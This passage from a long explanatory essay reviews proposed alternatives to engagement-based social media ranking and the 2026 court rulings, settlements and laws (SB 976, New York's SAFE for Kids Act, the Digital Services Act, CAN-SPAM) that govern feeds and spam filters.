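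The measured benefits of rankings meant to reduce hostility are small. The five that Stray and colleagues tested lowered affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations, and the Bluesky users whose feed gave extreme accounts less prominence said they enjoyed the site more after the election. Piccardi and colleagues changed how many hostile posts people saw on X, and *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports no significant change in rates of reposting and liking. This is encouraging, but a trial of 1,256 people over ten days could easily miss a loss of 1 or 2%, which a large platform would care about.

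Both approaches can also suppress the wrong posts. Software that detects hostility may flag posts in which people quote racist abuse they have received. Bridging can demote a complaint that matters a lot to one group but hardly matters to the other.

### Ranking by users' own values

A platform can avoid choosing the values itself by asking each user. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues built such a system for *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each of 19 values, the user gives each value a positive or negative weight, and the software combines the ratings and weights into a score for the post. Suppose someone gives caring a weight of +1 and dominance a weight of −1. A post about volunteers that expresses caring at 0.8 and no dominance scores 0.8. A boastful post that expresses caring at 0.1 and dominance at 0.9 scores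 −0.8.

The researchers ran two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, on participants' own X feeds. In the first, the weights came from a questionnaire about values. In the second, participants set the weights themselves and watched the feed change. They then saw the value-based ranking and X's ranking without labels, and could pick out the value-based one, though less reliably when they had adjusted several values at once.

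The average Kendall's tau between the value-based order and X's was 0.06, which means the two rankings agreed on the order of about 53% of pairs of posts, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. A platform that adopted the value-based ranking outright would therefore lose nearly everything its engagement model had learned.

The experiments tested whether people could recognise their values in a feed, rather than whether the feed left them better off. Ziv Epstein, who worked on this system and on the study of value misalignment, told 404 Media that feeds like this could become "value echo chambers". Epstein suspects that many people also want variety, but admits having no data on that.

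### Letting users adjust the feed

User controls let each person change their own results without changing the default formula. X has tried many designs, according to Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026). In one prototype, the user types a request such as "More funny content, less politics", and X's language model Grok turns it into topic sliders.

Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said that toggles may not capture what people want, and that even a perfectly stated preference is hard to turn into a feed. Bier added that X would have to decide whether someone who has opted out of news should hear about an earthquake.

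*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) gives some support to the first of these worries. Some participants got feeds built from an interview, others got feeds built from settings they filled in by hand, and everyone was asked to compare the result with a baseline feed.

| How the study learned what people wanted | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
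| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Manual settings | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The advantage for manual settings could be due to chance, but the one for interviews almost certainly isn't. So people seem to have preferences that a feed can satisfy, and the settings page is a poor way to collect them. Even so, *Social Media Feed Elicitation* found that nearly three in ten people preferred the baseline to a feed built from their own interview.

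Platforms rarely disclose how many people use their controls. Bier said that X's existing controls, such as a button that hides a topic for 24 hours, help "power users", which suggests that most people don't use them. In Gauthier and colleagues' 2023 experiment, 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed. X has since made that feed harder to reach. The blogger Zvi complains in *Twitter Thoughts For You* (2026) that users must now open the Following tab and then choose to sort it by date.

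Low use of a control doesn't prove that people are content with the default. In Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment, 89% of participants set time limits on their apps when researchers guided them through the setup. A control that takes four taps to find may get little use even if most people would like to have it.

### Limiting the length of sessions

A recommender can also be designed to end a session before the user regrets it. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation with no human participants.

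Their recommender has two modules. One earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. The other earns a point when the user avoids content and loses one when use goes on too long. Each simulated user weighs up actions with the formula

value = β × planned value + (1 − β) × habitual value

A user with a low β acts mostly out of habit and is slow to consider the later downsides of a long session.

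When the recommender only maximised engagement, simulated users who found most content addictive usually ended up overusing the platform. Adding the second module made overuse less common, but over time many users left altogether. Fewer left when the engagement module learned more slowly, which gave the second module time to adapt. In the best version, both modules learned from every interaction. This led more users to alternate between social media and other activities, and Livella and colleagues report that it did so without reducing engagement.

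The researchers decided in advance that long sessions would often lead to harm, and they wrote the rules for how users respond. The simulation therefore shows that the two aims needn't conflict under those assumptions, but not whether they conflict on Instagram. The evidence from real people concerns simpler tools that work outside the ranking. Optional time limits and turning off Netflix's autoplay each saved people a little over 20 minutes a day. An attempt to get people to go to bed by boosting reminder videos in the feed was followed by more late-night viewing.

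### Chronological feeds

A chronological feed orders posts by time instead of by the value model. This reduces engagement. Guess and colleagues found a large drop in time spent on Facebook and Instagram. In the experiment on X, people on the ranked feed engaged more than those on the chronological one, according to Nature Asia.

The benefits to users are much harder to find. Neither experiment found that turning ranking off improved political attitudes or well-being, and Milli and colleagues' participants preferred chronological tweets only when the subject was politics.

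Moehring and colleagues point out that sorting by time also rewards people for posting constantly. If someone follows 100 accounts, and 99 of them post once a day while the other posts 50 times, that one account supplies 50 of the 149 posts, or about a third of the feed. Moehring and colleagues also argue that today's feeds and chronological ones are not the only options, and the evidence mostly supports them. A chronological feed is still useful to someone following a football match or a flood, and it is easy to check that the platform is doing what it promised.

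### X's bonus for friends' posts

In July 2026 X changed one ranking weight to show people more posts from mutuals (accounts that follow each other). Bier called this a "small tweak" in an announcement quoted by Social Media Today, and said that without it replies had felt like "a battleground with people you don't recognize".

X raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 if the author and the viewer follow each other and the post is an original, not a reply or repost. The table applies this rule to the holiday photo and the provocation from the earlier example, and to two more posts with invented probabilities.

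| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Score without the bonus | Score with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Friend's photo that hardly anyone would answer | 20% | 0.2% | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Friend's provocation | 4% | 6% | 0.32 | 1.22 |
| Stranger's provocation | 4% | 6% | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The holiday photo now ranks above the stranger's provocation, as X intended. The second photo still ranks below it, because X multiplies the bonus by the predicted chance of a reply. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes X as boosting "posts from friends that the model thinks you'll reply to".

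The friend's provocation gains the most from the change. It scored 1.6 times as much as the holiday photo before, and 2.4 times as much after. This could be harmless, since people may well answer friends more kindly than strangers, but the formula still scores angry replies the same as warm ones.

By August, Bier had left the job and was describing the results on X. According to 404 Media, Bier said that giving the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts had cut ragebait roughly tenfold. This is a company claim, without published data or a definition of ragebait. The multiplier also doesn't match the code, where the change from 5 to 20 is a fourfold increase. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) questions the claimed drop in ragebait, based on the reporter's own feed.

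Zvi's count of a single feed is the nearest thing to an independent measurement. Accounts that Zvi followed supplied 27% of posts in April and 37% of the first 300 after the change, so strangers' share fell from 73% to 63%. If all the ragebait came from strangers, and their posts were as provocative as before, that drop would reduce ragebait by about a seventh. For ragebait to fall tenfold, the remaining posts from strangers would also have to be much milder. That is possible, but one person's feed is too little evidence to show it, and X made other changes between April and July.

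Zvi thought the feed had improved a lot, and so did many of the users Zvi quotes. But showing more posts from friends left less room for discovering new accounts. Some of these users complained that they now saw almost nothing except mutuals, and one asked for a mix of 90% friends and 10% strangers.

Zvi also suggests having Grok read replies and judge whether the person replying was glad to have seen the post. X could then predict friendly and hostile replies separately. Suppose hostile replies account for five of the six percentage points in the reply probability for the stranger's post, and X gives them no weight. The post's score falls to (0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.01) × 0.75, or about 0.05, and the holiday photo ranks above it without any bonus. It would be difficult to separate hostility from honest disagreement.

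X has built a cruder rule of its own, according to Mick. It would downrank a stranger's post by 70% if the post gets more than 7 reposts for every 100 likes, which X takes as a sign of "negativity". An appeal to find a missing child would probably exceed that ratio too. In early December the rule was switched off, but the friend bonus was still in force. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported in October that Musk had announced two more changes, meant to make the feed less dependent on likes, reposts and replies.

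### Why a test should last a year

Suppose a change makes each user spend 1% more time on a platform, but annoys some of them enough that an extra 0.25% of users leave every month. Total time is up by about 0.9% after two weeks, but the gain is gone after four months, because 1.01 × 0.9975⁴ is almost exactly 1. After a year, total time is 2% lower than it would have been without the change.

Moehring and colleagues therefore want platforms to keep some users on the old design for 12 months or more, far longer than Netflix's 60-day holdout experiment. Under their proposal, platforms would run these holdouts continuously, publish the combined results, and let an independent auditor check them. They also want companies to disclose how they judge their product teams, since teams rewarded for this quarter's usage have little reason to look for harm that appears next year.

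A long holdout would catch delayed effects like those of the sleep reminders. It would also measure the combined effect of many small changes. Twenty changes that each lower satisfaction by 0.01 points on a five-point scale would all pass their individual tests, but comparison with a holdout group would show a total drop of 0.2 points.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a "holdout" already in X's code. It sorts every combination of post and viewer into one of 100 groups, so that X can withhold some posts from some viewers, and its default setting is zero. The holdout can't replace the experiment that Moehring and colleagues propose, because every viewer would have some posts withheld and see others as normal. Measuring a ranking's effect on people over a year requires keeping the same people on the same ranking.

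Even a good holdout, like a shorter test, misses changes in what authors post. The result also depends on what the company measures. If it measures only time spent, it can't tell whether users became happier over the year or just formed stronger habits.

### When serving users pays

If a change cuts the time each user spends by 3%, a platform that sells advertising breaks even with about 3.1% more users than it would otherwise have (1/0.97 ≈ 1.031). Bier made this kind of argument for showing more posts from friends. According to Roboin, strong content brings people to X and emotional connection keeps them there.

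The argument is strongest when unhappy users can easily leave. It also applies to a subscription service such as Netflix, which charges the same fee whether someone watches for one hour or three, and loses money only if they cancel.

Optimising for retention works less well when people stay despite being worse off. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users leave only when their welfare drops below zero. Retention therefore protects them from a feed that is worse than having no feed, but not from one that is much worse than it could be. On a social network, even that protection can fail. The average student on TikTok would have paid to have it removed from the whole campus but had to be paid to quit while others stayed, so TikTok could make students worse off without losing them.

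Facebook's change in 2018 is the best-documented case of a platform accepting lower engagement. The company let users spend less time on Facebook partly because it feared they would otherwise leave, and the change seems to have helped keep them. But many users felt that their feeds had got worse, so accepting lower engagement didn't reliably bring the intended improvement.

A platform might hesitate to go further because of the money involved. If Meta's advertising revenue is proportional to time spent, a 1% loss of time costs the company almost $600 million a quarter. A company might accept that loss if it could measure the benefit to users and hope to recover the money through retention. It is unlikely to accept the loss year after year for a benefit that shows up only in surveys, unless its competitors have to do the same.

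### Who decides what is good for users?

Critics of these remedies can fairly ask why a platform or researchers should decide that people see fewer of the posts they respond to, since adults are entitled to enjoy an argument.

Platform staff already decide what a ranked feed favours. X's staff chose to count a reply as much as ten likes and a friend's reply as much as forty, and users never voted on either weight. A ranked feed has to give some weight to each kind of behaviour, and ranking by whatever people click on is one choice among many. This counters the claim that ranking by engagement is neutral, but it doesn't show that any particular replacement is better.

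The charge also applies much more to some remedies than to others. Time limits and value-based rankings carry out users' own choices, whereas a quality score doesn't, and it can make it harder for users to see bad material that they have good reasons to want. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that some people want to see the misinformation their relatives are reading so that they can talk to them about it. They also warn that a platform or government could use their method to impose values on everyone.

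Moehring and colleagues propose letting people choose between recommenders, with at least one designed for their long-term benefit. Choice alone won't help the many people who never open the settings, so the default matters most. A platform could make the new ranking the default, put a button for the old one at the top of the feed, and ask people after a month which they want to keep. It should ask during the day, because people who switch back late at night may regret it the next morning. If most people choose the old ranking after trying both, the platform was wrong about what they wanted.

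## What does the law now require of feeds and filters?

A law can make competing platforms change their feeds at the same time, so that none of them loses ground by going first.

Courts and legislators have tried three approaches to feeds. A court can make a company pay for harm that its design caused. A statute can restrict personalised feeds, so far mainly for children. A regulator can make platforms explain their recommenders, offer an alternative and look for harm themselves. Spam law, by contrast, regulates senders and mostly leaves filters alone.

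### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. The damages totalled $6 million, according to Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026). The case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what many similar claims are worth.

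The main legal obstacle was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law under which websites generally aren't liable for what their users post. The woman's lawyers therefore sued over infinite scroll, autoplay, recommendations and notifications rather than any particular post. The trial judge accepted that these claims concerned "product design and other non-speech issues" and let them go to the jury.

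The claims were for negligence. Jurors had to decide whether the companies had been careless in designing and running their services, or in failing to warn people about them, and whether that carelessness was a substantial factor in one person's harm. They didn't have to decide whether heavy use is a medical addiction or whether feeds harm most teenagers.

The companies asked the judge for a new trial or for judgment in their favour despite the verdict, as *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026) reported. The judge refused on 9 June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta then appealed, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

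Meta's second-quarter revenue works out to about $6 million every 13 minutes, so one verdict of that size hardly matters to it, but a thousand would cost $6 billion. The jury awarded money but could not order a new design, so any pressure to change the feed comes from the pending claims.

Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial, against Meta and Snap, began on 28 October. According to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*, two plaintiffs complained of features such as endless scrolling and Snapstreaks, which count how many days in a row two friends have sent each other pictures. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reported that Meta settled two days later, leaving Snap as the only defendant. Parents and school districts around the country are also suing Meta, and Google, Snap and TikTok face similar claims, according to Livermore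 Vine.

### New Mexico: $567 million and no change to the algorithm

*Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* (rawveg, 2026), a blog post that quotes the final order at length, describes the two phases of New Mexico's case against Meta. In March a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law about 75,000 times. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty came to $375 million.

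Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the second phase without a jury. The state argued that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a whole community. Biedscheid compared the platforms to factories, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The comparison suits this kind of claim because a factory can make a useful product and still have to pay to clean up a river it polluted.

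On 6 August Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treating young people. In the order, Biedscheid called Meta's platforms a "substantial contributing factor" in the state's youth mental health crisis and rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because the claim was about the platforms' features, not what other people had posted.

The state had also asked for changes to Meta's recommendation systems, but Biedscheid refused, granting "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". According to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026), which draws on a CNBC report, the judge thought ordering such changes could conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

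A New Mexico court ordered Meta to get better at detecting children under 13, make it easier to report their accounts, and help build a portal where schools can flag them. The measures run for five years, according to *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Meta said it would appeal.

The fund gives Meta little direct reason to change its ranking, because the company owes the same amount whatever it does next. The threat of further judgments is a stronger incentive. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, put the cost of fifty such judgments at $150 billion, though rawveg rightly calls this a thought experiment.

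### The settlement with the other states

Less than three weeks later, Meta settled with nearly all the other states for about an eighth of that sum. The states' case, led by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, had gone to trial in federal court in Oakland on 18 August. Meta had said it faced theoretical penalties of $1.4 trillion, according to *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates* (Sataua, 2026).

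The settlement, announced on 26 August, covers 47 states. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that the federal judge approved the main agreement the same day.

Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years. According to CalMatters, a little over $12 billion of this is firm, and the rest depends on other social media companies settling related claims. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) gives the company's 2025 revenue as $201 billion. Spread equally over the ten years, the full amount would be $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of that revenue.

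The table shows the defaults for users under 18, which only a parent can lift (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). The time limits also depend on competitors.

| Default for under-18s | Meta alone | If other platforms agree to similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time limit | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |

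This arrangement makes sense because a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok. When Allcott and colleagues paid adults to leave Instagram, the adults spent the time they saved on other apps. Meta has urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt similar measures, according to Daily Journal. It presumably wants its competitors to face the same disadvantage.

Meta must also hold back notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts from under-18s, and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must improve its methods for detecting minors. An independent auditor will have wide access to information and can take concerns to the attorneys general.

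Only one of the listed terms deals directly with how posts are ranked for a given teenager. It requires Meta to offer under-18s a feed that isn't personalised, but teenagers have to opt in. Few may do so if they behave like users of X, where most participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had been using the ranked feed. Larry Magid, an online-safety advocate who advises Meta, told Sataua that he switched Facebook to chronological order, found it boring and switched back.

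Under the two-hour daily limit, Meta gains no extra time from a more gripping feed if a teenager would use up the two hours anyway. But it still gains from holding the attention of teenagers below the limit, so the feed can go on rewarding the same behaviour within the permitted hours.

### Personalised feeds in California and New York

California's SB 976, passed in 2024, goes further because it changes the default. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main provisions. Platforms may not give minors an "addictive feed", meaning one based on their past behaviour, without a parent's verified consent. The law also limits a minor's feed to one hour a day by default. From 2027, platforms must assess whether each user is a minor.

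New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, also requires a parent's consent before a platform gives anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" or sends them notifications about one between midnight and 6 a.m. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $5,000. The attorney general must write the detailed rules. She proposed them in September 2025, and the act's main requirements take effect 180 days after they are final.

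Both laws define an addictive feed by the data it uses, not by what it is designed to maximise. Suppose a platform used a teenager's history to predict which posts they would say the next day had been worth their time, and ranked posts entirely by that prediction. The feed would count as addictive, while a list of the most-clicked posts in the country, the same for everyone, would not.

This makes the laws easier to enforce, since an inspector can check whether a feed uses someone's history much more easily than whether it serves them well. But a platform gains nothing under these laws by adopting a better objective. It can comply by getting parents' consent and leaving the ranking unchanged.

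### Is a personalised feed speech?

Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block SB 976 under the First Amendment. They relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court in 2024 treated a platform's choices about what to allow as protected expression. The Court did not decide whether that protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the contested provisions because he found the companies unlikely to win. His ruling distinguishes moderation, which can express a view, from a personalised feed, which he called "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". It treats a ban on posts encouraging self-harm as a moral judgment, but showing someone cat videos as only a prediction that they will watch.

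A mirror isn't a very good description of a ranked feed. Epstein and colleagues found that X's ranking tended to favour posts that fitted users' values less well, and people at X chose the weights the ranking used.

The legal conclusion could still be right. The First Amendment question is whether the ranking expresses something, and an engineer who raises the weight on replies because an A/B test went well isn't trying to express anything.

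By the same reasoning, a platform that favours reliable sources or demotes hostile posts has a better claim to protection, because it is making a value judgment. The ruling therefore leaves feeds that rank purely by engagement most exposed to regulation, and partly protects several of the remedies researchers have tested. A platform might exploit this by adding a token editorial rule and claiming that the whole feed is expression.

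Companies can also agree to restrictions that a legislature can't impose. SB 976 originally required platforms to hide like counts from minors by default, but in 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment. A year later, Meta agreed in its settlement not to show like counts to under-18s.

### Are courts treating editorial choices as product defects?

Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt that the March verdicts threaten far more than Meta. He imagines an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, but where every post is a video of paint drying. Nobody would get hooked, so he concludes that the harm must come from what people post, and Section 230 protects platforms from liability for that.

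The law professor Eric Goldman, quoted in Techdirt, calls the line between design and publication "illusory", because a social media service consists of other people's posts and its settings are decisions about how to present them. Masnick adds that every search engine ranks, every forum sorts and every email provider filters spam, so a lawyer could blame any of these choices for some later harm. A small forum, unlike Meta, probably can't afford to fight such claims.

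The plaintiffs answer that a company's own features are its own conduct, and both courts accepted this. They want Meta held responsible for building features that kept a child on the platform until three in the morning, not for what somebody posted there.

The paint-drying example shows that the features do no harm without content people want to see, but they can still make a difference when that content is there. In the Netflix experiment, people who turned autoplay off watched less, though they had the same programmes available as everyone else. A court can assess autoplay, night-time notifications or the lack of a stopping point without judging the programmes.

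Ranking is a harder case for the plaintiffs. Its purpose is to decide which posts someone sees, so a court can't judge it without considering whether other posts should have ranked higher. This makes Goldman's objection much stronger for recommendations than for notifications. Biedscheid's order comes close to this position, since it makes Meta pay for the effects of its design but doesn't tell it how to rank.

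Claims about deception avoid the problem. The states also accused Meta of misleading the public about the risks, and the settlement forbids further deceptive statements about safety features. A company can comply with that ban by telling the truth, without changing its feed.

The platforms' two main defences are also hard to combine. If a recommendation is the platform's own expression, the First Amendment may protect it, but Section 230 covers only other people's content. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court used this reasoning to let a mother sue over videos of a choking "challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. A platform that instead treats its recommendations as only predictions about the user may be covered by Section 230, but its First Amendment defence is weaker.

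### The European Union's Digital Services Act

European law relies less on lawsuits over past harm and more on continuing duties. The Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, since 2023. Several of its articles concern recommenders:

- **Article 27** requires platforms, other than small firms, to explain in their terms the main criteria their recommenders use and why some count for more than others.
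- **Article 38** requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user.
- **Articles 34 and 35** require the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, including to mental well-being and to children, and to reduce them. Changing the recommender is one of the listed ways to do this.
- **Article 25** prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users.

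Article 27 doesn't expressly require numbers, and a list of criteria without weights tells users little about what a feed favours.

Article 38 gives adults a choice that SB 976 gives only to children, but a platform can make that choice less useful by hiding the chronological feed or making people select it again every time they open the app. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make its unprofiled feeds easy to reach in the Netherlands and to stop switching people back to the profiled ones.

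Of the legal duties, the duty to reduce risks could affect ranking the most. The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and Meta in May 2024, partly over addictive design. In a separate case, TikTok agreed in August 2024 to stop running a scheme in the EU that rewarded people for watching videos.

In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design broke the law. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and thought TikTok would need to change the basic design of its service. TikTok can see the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which for Meta in 2025 would have been about $12 billion.

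The Commission's 2025 guidelines also recommend that platforms, when ranking content for children, give what children say they want priority over what their behaviour suggests. This comes closer than any of the other rules to replacing revealed preferences with stated ones, but the guidelines are not binding.

### Which rules reach the ranking objective

| Rule | What it requires of the ranking | What else it requires |
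|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict | Nothing directly | Damages |
| New Mexico order | Nothing | Payment, age checks, reporting tools |
| Settlement with the states | An unpersonalised feed as an option for under-18s | Limits on hours, notifications and like counts; age checks; an auditor |
| SB 976 | No personalised feed for minors without a parent's consent | Default time limit, age checks |
| New York's law | No personalised feed for minors without a parent's consent | No night-time notifications about such feeds without a parent's consent |
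| Digital Services Act, Articles 27 and 38 | An explanation, and an option without profiling | – |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Changes where needed to reduce serious risks | Regular risk assessments |

Most of these rules deal with who sees a ranked feed, for how long, or with what explanation. Of the rules in the table, only the duty to reduce risks could require a platform to change what an adult's ranked feed optimises, and even that duty doesn't specify weights or a better objective. That caution seems justified, because a regulator fixing the weights in 2018 might well have chosen to reward substantial comments, as Facebook did.

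### Spam law binds the sender

The main American spam law, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, sets rules for senders. Commercial emails must have honest sender details and subject lines, make clear that they are advertisements, and include a postal address and a way to opt out. The sender has ten business days to act on an opt-out. Regulators, states and internet providers can sue over violations, but ordinary recipients can't.

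The US CAN-SPAM Act doesn't require businesses to get permission before sending marketing email. An American garden centre may email 20,000 strangers as long as it stops writing to those who object. Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, it would generally need each person's consent first. The main exception is for existing customers, whom it may email about similar products if they can easily refuse.

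Such laws work best on senders who can be traced and have a reputation to protect. The owners of Storm, the network of hijacked computers that Kanich and colleagues infiltrated, would not have included the required postal address. CAN-SPAM also covers only commercial mail, so it doesn't regulate ordinary appeals from political campaigns.

Neither law specifies which messages Gmail should hide. A sender can follow CAN-SPAM exactly and still have its mail put in the spam folder, and in practice Google's own 0.3% limit on spam reports is stricter than anything in the statute.

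American law mostly protects providers that filter. One part of Section 230 protects a service that acts in good faith to block material it considers objectionable, and courts have applied it to filters. The Republican National Committee's failed suit over its fundraising mail shows that senders have little legal recourse. Masnick's warning about spam filters looks less urgent than the one about feeds, because filters have this extra protection for blocking.

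The protection makes sense, since a provider that had to defend every blocked message in court would block much less fraud. But it leaves recipients with few remedies when a filter blocks legitimate email. The Digital Services Act's rules on recommenders don't help them either, because ordinary email falls outside the Act's definition of an online platform.
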